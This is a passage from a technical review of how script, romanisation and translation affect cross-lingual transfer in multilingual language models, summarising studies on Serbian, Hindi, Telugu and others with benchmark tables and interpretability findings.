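Telugu differs from English in script, grammar, language family and amount of text, so a low Telugu score could come from any of these. A cleaner test keeps the language fixed and changes only the script. Serbian suits this well because its speakers use the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets about equally often. For example, "Beograd" and "Београд" are both the Serbian name for Belgrade, and a simple table of letters converts one spelling to the other.

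### The same sentence in two scripts

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared how five Gemma 3 models process Serbian sentences written in Latin and Cyrillic. The two versions of a sentence share no tokens but have nearly the same number of them, so heavier splitting of one script doesn't distort the comparison.

Karne used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. The score is the number of features active for both sentences, divided by the number active for at least one of them. If each sentence activates 100 features and they share 74, the score is 74 / 126 = 0.59. These are the average scores for 30 sets of sentences:

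| Gemma 3 model | Same sentence, two scripts | Paraphrase, same script | Unrelated sentences, two scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million weights | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 1 billion | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 4 billion | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 12 billion | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 27 billion | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

In the smallest model, the same sentence in the other script activates features only slightly more similar to the original's than an unrelated sentence does. In models with at least four billion weights, changing the script alters the active features less than rewording the sentence does. Script therefore seems to matter less as models grow, at least for a language that is common in both scripts. Karne measured features but not task scores, so we don't know whether the larger models answer questions equally well in both scripts.

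Most languages are less evenly balanced between scripts. People write Hindi and Arabic in Latin letters mainly in chats and on social media, with no fixed spelling. The reading test Belebele includes some languages in both their native script and Latin letters, and most of the models tested did better in the native script. Latin letters don't help a model that has rarely seen the language spelled that way.

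### Romanising the pretraining data

A model that learned every language in Latin letters from the start wouldn't have this problem. *One Form to Transfer Them All*, published in August 2026, reports on small decoder-only models pretrained on the same 21.7 billion words in three forms: the native script, the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), which spells words as they sound, and romanised text from Uroman, a rule-based program that covers almost every script.

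The words came from eight languages in four pairs: English and Spanish, Russian and Polish, Hindi and Urdu, and Tamil and Malayalam. The languages in each of the last three pairs are related but use different scripts, and romanisation can make the relationship visible. For example, the Hindi and Urdu sentences for "the book is very good" share no letters in their native scripts, but the team romanises both as "kitaab bahut achchhii hai".

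Romanised pretraining gave the best average score on every test at all three model sizes. On the eight pretraining languages the gain was small. The largest romanised model averaged 84.9 on sorting requests by intent, against 82.9 for the native-script one. The gains were larger in languages missing from the pretraining data. These are F1 scores for the largest models, which have about one billion weights:

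| Test | Pretraining text | Arabic | Bengali | Greek | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intents, no training in the language | native script | 15.7 | 3.6 | 11.6 | 36.1 |
| | IPA | 13.0 | 25.7 | 19.2 | 21.5 |
| | romanised | 13.3 | 31.2 | 19.3 | 44.4 |
| Intents, after tuning on the language | native script | 57.5 | 59.2 | 61.5 | 67.5 |
| | IPA | 61.9 | 68.4 | 71.0 | 68.9 |
| | romanised | 64.7 | 70.1 | 71.3 | 75.6 |
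| Inference, after tuning on the language | native script | 65.6 | 66.2 | 68.4 | 72.3 |
| | IPA | 65.6 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 69.1 |
| | romanised | 71.3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 78.3 |

The effect of script is clearest in Bengali. None of the eight pretraining languages uses its script, so the native-script model scored only 3.6. In Latin letters, the model could probably recognise some Bengali words because the language is related to Hindi. Arabic shares its script with Urdu, and without any training in Arabic the native-script model did slightly better than the romanised one.

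Romanisation does little to French except remove its accents, yet after tuning on French, romanised pretraining raised its intent score by 8 points, more than Arabic's 7. Removing a script barrier can't directly explain the French gain. All the models have vocabularies of 100,000 tokens, and the native-script models divide theirs among six scripts, which leaves fewer tokens for Latin-script words. Some of the benefit of romanisation may therefore come from using the vocabulary more efficiently. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of shared words.

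IPA helped Bengali and Greek but did worse than romanisation almost everywhere. Without tuning, it was also much worse than native text in French. French and English spell many words the same way, such as "nation", but pronounce them differently, so phonetic spelling hides the similarity. The team also blames errors in the program that produced the phonetic text.

Most people would want answers in their usual script, but romanised text can't always be converted back without errors, and the team didn't test this step. For summaries, the team compared romanised outputs with romanised references. This may slightly raise the scores, because romanisation can make two different words look the same (Spanish "esta" and "está").

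### Switching to Latin letters after pretraining

Developers who start from a finished model can still romanise its fine-tuning data. The same team got poor results when it tried this with its native-script models. On the eight pretraining languages, the largest model's average score on intents fell from 82.9 to 64.0, with Hindi dropping from 84.7 to 57.1 and Tamil from 82.3 to 52.5.

Romanising the tuning and test data had the opposite effect on GPT-2 Large, an older model pretrained on English. It raised the model's average on the same test from 45.0 to 60.9 and its Malayalam score from 26.0 to 60.3. Romanisation replaces the script a model has learned, so it hurts a model that already processes Malayalam well and helps one that can barely process it.

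Llama 2 is closer to GPT-2 in this respect. In *RomanSetu*, Husain, Dabre and colleagues (2024) continued the pretraining of Llama 2 7B on about 500 million words each of Hindi, Marathi, Gujarati, Tamil and Malayalam, together with English. They trained one version on native scripts and another on romanised text, then instruction-tuned each version in the script it had been trained on. They argue that the model needed this extra pretraining to use romanised text because most of the Latin-script text it had learned from was English.

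These are the averages over the five languages after instruction tuning. The team converted the romanised model's answers back to the native script before scoring them.

| Task | Native script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|
| Translating into English | 49.8 | 50.8 |
| Translating from English | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| Summarising | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| Answering from a passage | 16.8 | 20.3 |
| Choosing a likely cause or effect | 37.3 | 45.5 |
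| Judging sentiment | 88.9 | 82.4 |
| Inference | 42.3 | 38.4 |
| Yes/no questions | 60.0 | 47.0 |

(The translation scores are chrF, which measures overlap in short runs of characters. Answering from a passage used one worked example in the prompt, because the scores without one were close to zero.)

Romanisation helped whenever the model had to write text, but gave mixed results when it had to choose a label. The gain in translation from English is smaller than the paper's summary reports. The summary gives the romanised model an average of 46.9, but the paper's scores for each language average 40.8. The 46.9 looks like a copying error, because it matches the native-script model's average in a different comparison.

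In that other comparison, Husain and colleagues scored both models' translations in Latin letters, and the romanised model's lead grew from about 3 points to about 7. They take this to mean that converting answers back to the native script introduces errors that hide part of the gain.

### Transliterated prompts

The cheapest way to use romanisation is to change only the prompt. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Role of Transliteration in In-Context Learning for Low-resource Languages*, gave models text in its original script, in Latin letters, or in both. Each prompt contained a few worked examples in the same form, and the models had no further training. The scores are averages over languages in non-Latin scripts:

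| Model | Name tagging: original | Latin | both | Topics: original | Latin | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8 | 67.9 | 66.3 | 37.2 | 21.6 | 48.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 69.5 | 71.5 | 67.7 | 50.6 | 33.2 | 48.6 |
| BLOOM 7B | 65.6 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 53.5 | 24.3 | 53.2 |
| BLOOM 1B | 51.6 | 56.5 | 64.0 | 42.4 | 22.0 | 43.8 |

Writing the text only in Latin letters helped slightly with name tagging but worked badly for topic classification, where Llama 2's score fell by more than a third. Names often stay recognisable, since a romanised place name is usually close to the English one. To recognise a topic, the model has to understand ordinary words, and it may never have seen them in that spelling. Giving Llama 2 the text in both the original script and Latin letters raised its topic score by 11 points, but the other large models gained nothing.

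Prompting and pretraining give different results because a prompt can only draw on what the model has already learned. If "kitaab" was rare in its pretraining data, a prompt can't teach the model that the word means "book". Llama 2's scores in the RomanSetu experiment support this. With three examples in the prompt, it translated into English equally badly from native scripts (23.4) and romanised text (23.5) before the extra pretraining. Afterwards, the romanised version scored 41.6 and the native-script version 37.1.

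The style of romanisation matters too. In early tests with Llama 2, Husain and colleagues got better translations from Hindi when they romanised it the way people write it informally than when they used a fixed letter-by-letter scheme. Ma and colleagues used Uroman, whose rules don't follow local habits, so their results may understate what more natural romanisation could do. None of these teams romanised the test questions for a model tuned only on English. That would be an easy way to find out how much of the collapse comes from the script, although the poor topic scores suggest that romanising wouldn't help much.

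### Latin letters inside the model

Romanisation also turns up inside models whose inputs and outputs are both in other scripts. Researchers found it with the logit lens, a method that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A model normally makes a prediction only after its last layer. It multiplies the final internal state by a matrix U, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. The state has the same size after every layer, so one can apply the same step early:

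p_ℓ = softmax(U h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ, softmax turns scores into probabilities, and p_ℓ gives the probability of each token if the model stopped at that layer. Using this method, Nie and colleagues had found mostly English candidate tokens in the middle layers of Llama 3.

Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *RomanLens*, applied the logit lens to models completing short tasks in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam, Georgian and Chinese. In one example, Llama 2 7B translated the French "porte" (door) into Hindi as दरवाज़ा, or "darwaza". Between layers 20 and 29, pieces such as "w" and "aza" were sometimes the top predictions before Hindi letters replaced them. They call this latent romanisation, and found it in all the languages except Chinese.

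Many words do not pass through a romanised stage. The team counted how often a romanised piece had a probability above 0.1 in the last ten layers of Gemma 2 9B. The rate in any layer was at most about 1 per cent for the first piece of a word, but reached about 20 per cent for the last piece in most languages. The method is also hard to use when a tokeniser splits characters into bytes, because a single byte may not stand for any letter.

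Saji and colleagues tested whether romanised and native words carry the same meaning inside the model by swapping internal states between prompts. Suppose one prompt is to translate "sun" into Italian and another is to translate "elephant". If the state for "elephant" replaces the state for "sun" early enough, the model writes the Italian for "elephant". This worked almost equally well whether the swapped state came from a romanised Indian word or the same word in its native script. The test used simple, common words, so the result may not extend to whole passages.

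In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked Llama and Aya models to transliterate Malayalam words into Devanagari (the script of Hindi), Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek letters. Romanised pieces appeared in the upper layers for every target script, even though neither the input nor the output was in Latin letters. The team proposes that Latin script is a shared base from which models produce the others.

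This evidence needs some caution because models don't learn to make predictions from their middle layers, so the logit lens can give misleading probabilities. The team treats its results as a sign of what one can read from a layer, not as proof of cause. The makeup of the vocabulary may also explain the results. If most of a model's vocabulary is in Latin script, a state that represents the sound "ka" may be close to the token "ka" simply because there are few other candidates.

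### A few attention heads that control the script

Gurgurov and colleagues went on to test causes directly. They fed Llama 3.1 8B the same 900 sentences in native and romanised form and averaged the internal states for each form. The difference between the two averages gives a direction at every layer:

v_ℓ = (mean romanised state − mean native state) / (length of that difference)

Adding a multiple of v_ℓ to the model's state at every layer made it answer Hindi requests in Latin letters, while largely keeping the meaning. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. An average of the directions for Hindi and Arabic also worked on languages not used to make it, turning answers in Cyrillic, Greek, Thai and other scripts into Latin letters. The reverse direction was less precise, and sometimes pushed Polish towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai and French towards Arabic. The direction therefore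 seems to separate Latin script from all others, without specifying which other script to use.

The team also searched for the parts of the model that control which script it writes in. Each of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention heads, which run in parallel. The team ran the model on native and romanised versions of the same prompt, copied one head's output from the native run into the romanised run, and measured how far the next token moved towards the native script. Five heads in the later layers had the largest effect. Copying all five at every step made the model answer all 70 romanised Hindi prompts in Devanagari. Copying them only at the first token worked for 36 per cent of the prompts, and copying just two or three of the heads mostly had no effect.

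Latin output had no such control point. When the team copied romanised states into native prompts, many heads had small effects and none had a large one. Switching off the ten most important heads made the model answer 20 per cent of native-script prompts in Latin letters, but never made it answer romanised prompts in native script. The model seems to fall back on Latin script when its mechanism for other scripts fails.

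If that is right, English-only tuning could do a lot of damage by disturbing a few components near the end of the network. This would fit the XQuAD results, in which full fine-tuning on English hurt non-Latin scripts most, and it would fit what Tamo and colleagues found, that the last layers control the output language. It fits TyDiQA-GoldP much less well, because Finnish, Indonesian and Swahili also collapsed there, and they use the same script as English. The model also has other ways of producing the right script, since 80 per cent of prompts kept theirs without the ten heads. Gurgurov and colleagues didn't examine a model tuned on English, but someone could run the same search before and after tuning on SQuAD.

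### Separate neurons for the same language

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion to Karne's. They measured how often each neuron in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models responds to text in each language. A neuron that responds equally to nearly all languages gives little information about any of them, so they kept only the neurons whose activity is concentrated in one or a few languages, which they call language-associated.

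Romanising a language changed most of this set of neurons. In Llama 3 8B, the neurons for native and romanised text had an average overlap of about 0.25, on the scale Karne used. Shuffling the words of each sentence had a much smaller effect, with an overlap of about 0.60. The neurons for romanised text also had almost no overlap with those for English.

Karne counted every active feature, while Verma and colleagues deliberately left out the neurons that serve all languages, which is where shared meaning is most likely to be. The two studies also cover different languages. Serbian is common in both scripts, but romanised Bengali and Korean are rare. A model can also represent a Hindi word's meaning the same way in both scripts, as Saji and colleagues found, and still use different neurons to recognise and write the letters.

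Verma and colleagues argue that the split isn't caused by a lack of romanised text, because the larger models understand romanised input. They tested this by having the models translate into English with eight examples in the prompt, and compared the translations with references using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similar meaning. The results support their argument for some languages only:

| Language | Llama 3 8B: native | romanised | Gemma 2 9B: native | romanised |
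|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Bengali | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Korean | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Both models translate romanised Russian nearly as well as Cyrillic Russian, so a shortage of romanised training text is unlikely to fully explain why the two scripts activate separate neurons. In Korean and Bengali, however, translation scores fall sharply when the text is romanised. The models were clearly trained on too little romanised text in those languages, which could explain the low neuron overlap between scripts.

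Neurons specific to one script mattered a great deal in tests on Hindi. The team replaced the activity of the neurons that respond only to native-script Hindi with their average activity on English text. In Llama 3 8B, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose to almost eight times its original value. In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B it fell to a third, but only because the model had often switched to fluent English. Doing the same to the neurons shared between native and romanised Hindi changed perplexity by about 5 per cent in both models. According to the paper's abstract, generation depends most on neurons that stay the same when the surface of the text changes. That is true for shuffled word order, but when the script changes, generation depends most on the script-specific neurons.

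When the team switched off the Hindi neurons that survive shuffling, Llama 3.2 1B began mixing scripts inside single words, writing "Lockwood" as "लockwood", with only the first letter in Devanagari. The mT5 models of Xue and colleagues made similar mistakes in Russian after English tuning. The Llama result shows that disabling a limited set of neurons can produce this error, but it doesn't prove that the mT5 errors had the same cause.

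Verma and colleagues and Gurgurov and colleagues agree that models have dedicated components for non-Latin scripts, and that disturbing them can push Hindi output into Latin letters. They disagree about the role of Latin script. Romanised Hindi activates few of the same neurons as English, which one might not expect if Latin script were a common base for all languages. Both could be right if the romanised pieces in the upper layers represent sounds that the model then converts to writing, and have little to do with English. This would also explain why romanising a prompt doesn't give a model access to what it learned in English.

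### Tuning on Arabic

If script affects transfer, a model tuned on one language should improve most in languages with a similar script. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) tested this in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They used LoRA to tune models on 4,800 Belebele questions in six Arabic dialects, then tested them on 100 other questions per language. The test languages included Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese, which are Semitic languages like Arabic, and Japanese, Korean and French, which are unrelated to it. Maltese is a useful control because it is written in Latin letters.

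These are the percentages of correct answers before and after tuning, for four of the seven models:

| Model | Amharic | Hebrew | Maltese | Japanese | Korean | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30 → 52 | 41 → 85 | 32 → 73 | 55 → 84 | 56 → 88 | 58 → 91 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27 → 50 | 66 → 91 | 29 → 73 | 69 → 89 | 78 → 91 | 82 → 89 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52 → 55 | 87 → 88 | 85 → 86 | 93 → 94 | 90 → 90 | 91 → 91 |
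| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43 → 45 | 81 → 85 | 72 → 70 | 83 → 83 | 88 → 87 | 89 → 91 |

OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models improved greatly in every language, and the other models hardly changed. The worse a model did before tuning, the more it tended to gain. After allowing for that, models gained 8 points less in the Semitic languages than in the others. GPT-OSS-120B gained 41 points on average from reasoning step by step before answering, with no tuning, compared with 33.5 from tuning. Haj Ahmed and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly taught the weak models the format of the task, in which they had to name the right option directly.

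The team also found no effect of script, but their experiment was a weak test of it. They treated Arabic and Hebrew as similar in script because both are abjads, which mostly write consonants. The two share no letters, though, so a model receives entirely different tokens. None of the six test languages uses the Arabic script, so a comparison with Persian or Urdu, which do, would have been a more direct test. With 100 questions per language, a difference of a few points may also be due to chance.

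The study is more informative about forgetting. Across all seven models and six languages, the largest drop was two points, so tuning Qwen3 on a single language didn't damage the others. But the team scored only the probabilities of the four answer options, so a model that could no longer write Korean could still have done well.

### Names that change when the script does

Script can also matter when a model has to recall a fact instead of finding it in a passage. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) tested five open models that write out their reasoning before answering. It asked about local subjects, such as a Serbian monastery, that a model has probably read about in only one or a few languages. It asked the questions both in the language where the knowledge originated and in others.

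A regression predicted whether an answer was correct, accounting for the model, the language in which the knowledge originated, and how well the model reads the language of the question, as measured by Belebele. Asking in a language that shares a script with the original language raised the chance of a correct answer by 12 percentage points on one test set and 13 on the other. Asking in a language from the same family made no significant difference, and neither did asking in the original language itself, once the scripts matched.

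The team acknowledges that translators may have made more mistakes with rare names when they had to change the script, which could inflate the estimate. To test the role of names directly, it began the model's reasoning with the name in its original language and script. Compared with the same opening words without the name, this raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points across three models when the scripts differed and by 0.5 when they matched. Accuracy was still lower when the scripts differed, but the gap narrowed from about 6.5 points to 5, so names are only part of the problem.

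Bandarkar and colleagues then trained two of the models to consider how a name might have changed in translation. They generated a few hundred examples with Google's Gemini, rewrote the reasoning in each model's own style, and tuned the models on the results with LoRA. One example is a Hungarian question about when "Dzeelda" came out, with reasoning that this is probably the video game Zelda. The examples weren't meant to teach the models any new facts, so an improvement should come from better use of what they had already learned.

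The improvement was small. On one test set, Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 15.1 to 16.3 per cent for non-Latin scripts and from 20.1 to 20.8 per cent for Latin scripts. The team suspects that reinforcement learning would work better but lacked the computing power to try it.

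## Does translating the test data or the training data close the gap?

Translate-test uses a translation system to turn a Telugu question and its passage into English, so a model tuned on English no longer has to recognise Telugu letters, put split characters back together or write an answer in Telugu. If any of those steps caused the collapse on TyDiQA-GoldP, translate-test should prevent it. Translate-train leaves the test in Telugu and gives the model Telugu examples to learn from. Borchert and colleagues tried both methods on the same four models, and the two methods gave very different results for Llama and Gemma.

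### How an answer survives translation

A label can stay the same after translation, since a sentence that contradicts another in English should still contradict it in Thai. An answer taken from a passage is harder to carry over, because the translator may word it differently inside the passage and on its own, so that the translated answer no longer appears in the translated passage. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Frustratingly Easy Label Projection for Cross-lingual Transfer*, proposed EasyProject, which puts markers around the answer before translating. Borchert and colleagues used it with NLLB, Meta's open translation model for about 200 languages. For translate-test, they translated the marked test data into English, used the words between the markers as the reference answer, and dropped every question whose markers had disappeared. For translate-train, they marked and translated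 the English training data in the same way, then trained a new LoRA correction on the translations, on top of the English-tuned weights.

Placing the markers requires knowing the answer already, so this version of translate-test works only for scoring. A real user would also want the answer in Russian. García Ferrero (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing*, defines translate-test to include translating the prediction back into the language of the question.

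Borchert and colleagues don't say how many questions they dropped. *Just Use XML* (D K, Biemann and Hatzel, 2026) measured how many marked phrases EasyProject's translator preserves across about 200 languages. It kept 86 per cent when a text had a single marker, but 48 per cent with the most complex arrangement of markers. TyDiQA-GoldP has one answer per question, so the first figure is the better guide to how many questions survived. Those questions may be easier than the ones dropped.

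The best kind of marker depends on the translator's training. *Contextual Label Projection for Cross-Lingual Structured Prediction* (2023) reports that numbered square brackets survived 88.2 per cent of the time and XML tags only 6.2 per cent. After D K and colleagues trained NLLB on sentence pairs containing XML tags, it preserved 92.5 per cent of single markers. Tags also show which phrase is which when a passage has several. With plain brackets, the developer has to guess by translating each phrase separately and looking for a similar string.

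Adding markers before translation can make the translation worse, so *Constrained Decoding for Cross-lingual Label Projection* (2024) describes a method that adds them afterward. The damage is small, though, in the scores D K and colleagues report for XQuAD passages on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. EasyProject's translator averaged 80.8 and plain NLLB 82.3, while D K and colleagues' own tagged version scored 82.4.

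### Llama fails on English text too

These are the exact-match scores on TyDiQA-GoldP. The first column shows the original English questions, and the other two are averages over the eight other languages:

| Model | English questions | Translate-test | Translate-train |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Large | 49.1 | 41.1 | 40.1 |
| mT5-XL | 55.2 | 47.9 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6 | 2.5 | 42.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 2.3 | 49.9 |

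Translating the test data did not help Llama or Gemma, which had scored about 2.4 without it. With translation, Llama's scores ranged from 0.6 on the Korean questions to 5.0 on the Bengali ones. Gemma got no Korean question right and scored highest on Telugu, at 9.0.

In this test the passage, the question and the right answer are all in English, so the score of 2.5 can't be due to script, the tokeniser, a shortage of Telugu in pretraining or a habit of answering in English. Those causes may still matter elsewhere, but something else can produce a score this low without them.

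Poor translation doesn't explain the gap either. XLM-R scored only 8 points lower on the same translated questions than on the English originals, so most passages must still contain a findable answer.

Exact match could mark Llama's answers wrong over small differences in wording. If the markers enclose "2.6 to 3.15 billion km" and Llama writes "from 2.6 to 3.15 billion km", the answer scores zero. But XLM-R faces the same risk, since it also has to pick exactly the marked words. Llama also scored 55.6 on English questions under the same rule, and differences in wording would have to turn about 19 of every 20 correct answers into wrong ones to bring that down to 2.5.

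The reference answers might have been in the wrong language, though this explanation doesn't fit well. If the team compared Llama's English answers with references in Russian or Korean, nearly all the answers would be marked wrong. XLM-R might be unaffected, because it outputs a position in the passage instead of words. Ri, Kiyono and Takase (2024), in *Self-Translate-Train*, left question answering out of their translate-test experiment because the answers come out in a different language from the references. But Borchert and colleagues describe using markers to carry the answer across, which should prevent this mismatch. Many answers that are plain numbers would also have matched, giving a score somewhat above 2.5.

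The training settings are an unlikely cause, because the same trained model does well on English questions. The problem must have arisen after training. One possible cause is merging the LoRA correction into the weights, since Llama and Gemma have four-bit weights and merging into them can introduce rounding errors. If the team measured the English score before merging and the others afterwards, that alone could make the scores differ. However, the English-tuned Llama did well on XNLI in every language the team tested, which is evidence against this explanation. Other possible causes are differences in the prompt, leftover markers or the point at which the model stops writing.

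There are other signs that the set-up was fragile. In the results for NusaX, the sentiment test, Gemma's translate-test scores match its untranslated scores to two decimal places in all ten languages, probably because one row is a copy of the other. Llama trained on translated data with X-Mixup, another method in the same paper, scored 37.3 in Finnish but exactly 0 in both Korean and Swahili. Ordinary LoRA training on the same kind of data reached 53.6 in Korean and 53.5 in Swahili, so the 0 in Korean can't mean that Llama is unable to read Korean.

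A simple check would be to translate the English test questions into Arabic and back, then score Llama on the result. A score near 50 would suggest a real difference between languages, while a score near 2 would suggest that the evaluation caused the gap.

### What training on translations repairs

Training on translated data (translate-train) raised Llama by 40 points and Gemma by 47. Three passes over some translated questions can't have taught Llama Arabic or Swahili, so it already had most of what it needed. XLM-R and mT5 had transferred well without translation, and they gained less: 3.8 points for XLM-R and 0.9 for mT5. In Russian, translate-train lowered both models' scores, from 41.5 to 33.2 for mT5 and from 30.2 to 24.5 for XLM-R.

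With the scores off the floor, differences between languages become visible:

| Language | mT5-XL | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama minus mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 33.5 | 43.8 | 39.7 | +6.2 |
| Bengali | 46.7 | 46.7 | 26.1 | −20.6 |
| Finnish | 38.9 | 44.7 | 44.3 | +5.4 |
| Indonesian | 49.8 | 57.5 | 56.6 | +6.8 |
| Korean | 46.8 | 59.8 | 53.6 | +6.8 |
| Russian | 33.2 | 38.8 | 37.2 | +4.0 |
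| Swahili | 51.5 | 59.7 | 53.5 | +2.0 |
| Telugu | 73.7 | 48.4 | 31.8 | −42.0 |

Llama beats mT5 in six of the eight languages, including Arabic, Korean and Russian, so a non-Latin script alone doesn't seem to hold it back. It loses badly in Bengali and Telugu, which its tokeniser splits into the most pieces and which have little text in its pretraining data. Those two factors seem to hold Llama back only in these languages. The limit of 512 tokens per example, which cuts Telugu passages very short, may also contribute.

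### Sentence pairs

On XNLI, where the model only has to choose a label, translate-test changed each model's average by less than two points. Llama went from 77.4 to 79.1 and Gemma from 80.5 to 80.0. Llama's scores changed more in some languages. It gained 12.7 points in Swahili and 6.4 in Urdu, where it had been weak, but lost 3.5 in Chinese and 1.7 in Russian, where it had been strong. Translate-train worked better than translate-test in Urdu (76.9 against 69.0) and worse in Swahili (67.4 against 73.3).

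XNLI's test sets are translations of English sentences, so translate-test turns them back into English. Llama's score falls from 91.5 on the original English to 79.1 on the back-translated sentences. When Borchert and colleagues gave XLM-R the original English next to each translated pair, it scored 87.2, about as well as it does in English. When they used NLLB's English translation instead, it scored 77.2.

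### Translate-test with English encoders

Researchers long treated translate-test as a weak baseline. In *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification*, Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues (2023) argued that earlier researchers had used poor translations and overlooked a mismatch between the human-written English a model trains on and the machine-translated English it is tested on. They reduced the mismatch by retraining the translation model NLLB so that its output resembled the training data, and by adding training examples that NLLB had translated into another language and back.

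The tests were six classification tasks. These are the accuracies on four of them, with the average over all six:

| Method | XNLI | XCOPA | XStoryCloze | Review stars | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, zero-shot transfer | 80.1 | 69.1 | 84.6 | 60.6 | 69.6 |
| XLM-R, translate-train | 84.3 | 67.6 | 86.7 | 60.8 | 70.9 |
| RoBERTa, basic translate-test | 79.9 | 72.9 | 89.3 | 57.6 | 70.6 |
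| RoBERTa, improved translate-test | 85.9 | 75.7 | 91.2 | 59.1 | 72.9 |
| DeBERTa, improved translate-test | 86.7 | 81.3 | 93.8 | 59.2 | 76.2 |

Once the text is translated into English, a multilingual model is no longer needed, and stronger English encoders such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa can be used instead. These did best on tasks that need common sense. Predicting a customer's star rating for a product needs less knowledge, and there translation errors outweighed the benefit of the stronger model.

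The team also estimated where the losses come from. Write acc(A, B) for the accuracy after training on A and testing on B. The cost of the mismatch between human and machine English is

shift = [acc(round trip, round trip) − acc(original, round trip)] / 2

It divides by two because a round trip involves two translations. The cost of a poor match between the model's representations of two languages is

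misalignment = acc(translated, translated) − acc(English, translated) − shift

For XLM-R, misalignment was small in most tasks. The bigger problem was that the model represented low-resource languages less well, which translated training data can't fix.

The difference between the first two terms of the second formula, calculated from Borchert and colleagues' scores, gives a rough comparison. For Llama it is 3.3 points on XNLI and 40.5 on TyDiQA-GoldP. For XLM-R it is 3.8 points on TyDiQA-GoldP. Llama's large difference on TyDiQA-GoldP is hard to attribute to how Llama represents languages in general, because it doesn't appear on XNLI. The shift term can't explain it either, since training on round-trip data raised RoBERTa's translate-test accuracy on XNLI by only 5.3 points, a tenth of what Llama lost on translated questions.

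### Llama 3 in 127 languages

Schmidt, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation for Model Stacking Unlocks Cross-Lingual NLU in 200+ Languages*, compared zero-shot transfer and translate-test in 127 mostly low-resource languages. They used a Llama 3 8B that other researchers had converted into an encoder, so it processed each text in both directions and chose labels instead of generating text. They also built a third option, which feeds the output of NLLB's encoder directly into Llama without first translating the text into English.

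To connect the two models, the team trained a matrix that converts NLLB's vectors into the form Llama expects as input, along with a LoRA correction to Llama. The original Llama and the combined model each turned the same English sentence into a vector, and training reduced the squared difference between the two vectors. This needed only English text, because NLLB already represents a sentence and its translation similarly. In a second stage, the team trained the combined model to imitate a Llama tuned on the task.

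| Test | Llama 3, zero-shot transfer | Translate-test, small NLLB | Translate-test, large NLLB | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 68.9 | 78.7 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| Inference, Turkic languages | 46.7 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 82.2 |
| Inference, Indigenous American languages | 40.9 | 52.0 | 50.9 | 64.0 |
| NusaX | 54.5 | 78.3 | 82.4 | 82.1 |
| Belebele | 48.2 | 60.7 | 64.2 | 62.6 |

Translate-test beat zero-shot transfer on every test, by 33 points in the Turkic languages, so translation works for choosing labels in languages that Llama 3 barely knows. It doesn't bring Llama up to its English performance, which was 94.0 on Belebele's English questions. In the Indigenous American languages, the larger translator was no better than the small one, and the combined model beat the small one by 12 points. A mistranslation loses what the original said, while the encoder's vectors may keep some of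 it.

The combined model can't write answers, so it can't help with the questions on which Llama's performance collapsed. Schmidt and colleagues say that writing answers would require a finer, token-by-token match between the two models.

### A model that translates its own training data

Ri and colleagues started from the idea that a model tuned on English may have learned how two languages correspond but fail to use this. They used Llama 2 7B to translate English training data into German, Russian, Thai and Chinese, with eight example translations in the prompt, and then tuned the same model on both the English data and the translations. For SQuAD, the model translated the passages sentence by sentence, with tags around the answers. A filter discarded translations that were far too long or short, or that never ended. This removed about 10 per cent of translations in most languages and about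 half in Thai.

| Test | Tuning data | German | Russian | Thai | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | English | 30.1 | 25.0 | 8.1 | 21.1 |
| | English and own translations | 36.4 | 34.0 | 7.7 | 27.1 |
| XQuAD | English | 60.3 | 49.3 | 34.5 | 66.3 |
| | English and own translations | 61.7 | 57.8 | 46.4 | 77.7 |
| XNLI | English | 79.7 | 76.9 | 53.7 | 74.1 |
| | English and own translations | 81.6 | 78.5 | 56.3 | 78.5 |

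Llama 2 was trained on far less text in other languages than Llama 3.1, and it wrote out its answers. After LoRA tuning on 10,000 English questions, it still scored 66 in Chinese and 49 in Russian on XQuAD, better than before tuning. Near-zero scores are therefore not the normal result of tuning a decoder-only model on English questions.

Two features of the experiment may have helped. The English data included eight examples in the target language, to make the comparison with the translations fair, and even a few examples may be enough to keep a model answering in the right language. The team also ran each setting six times and reported only the best four runs to leave out failed ones, so the table wouldn't show whether some runs collapsed.

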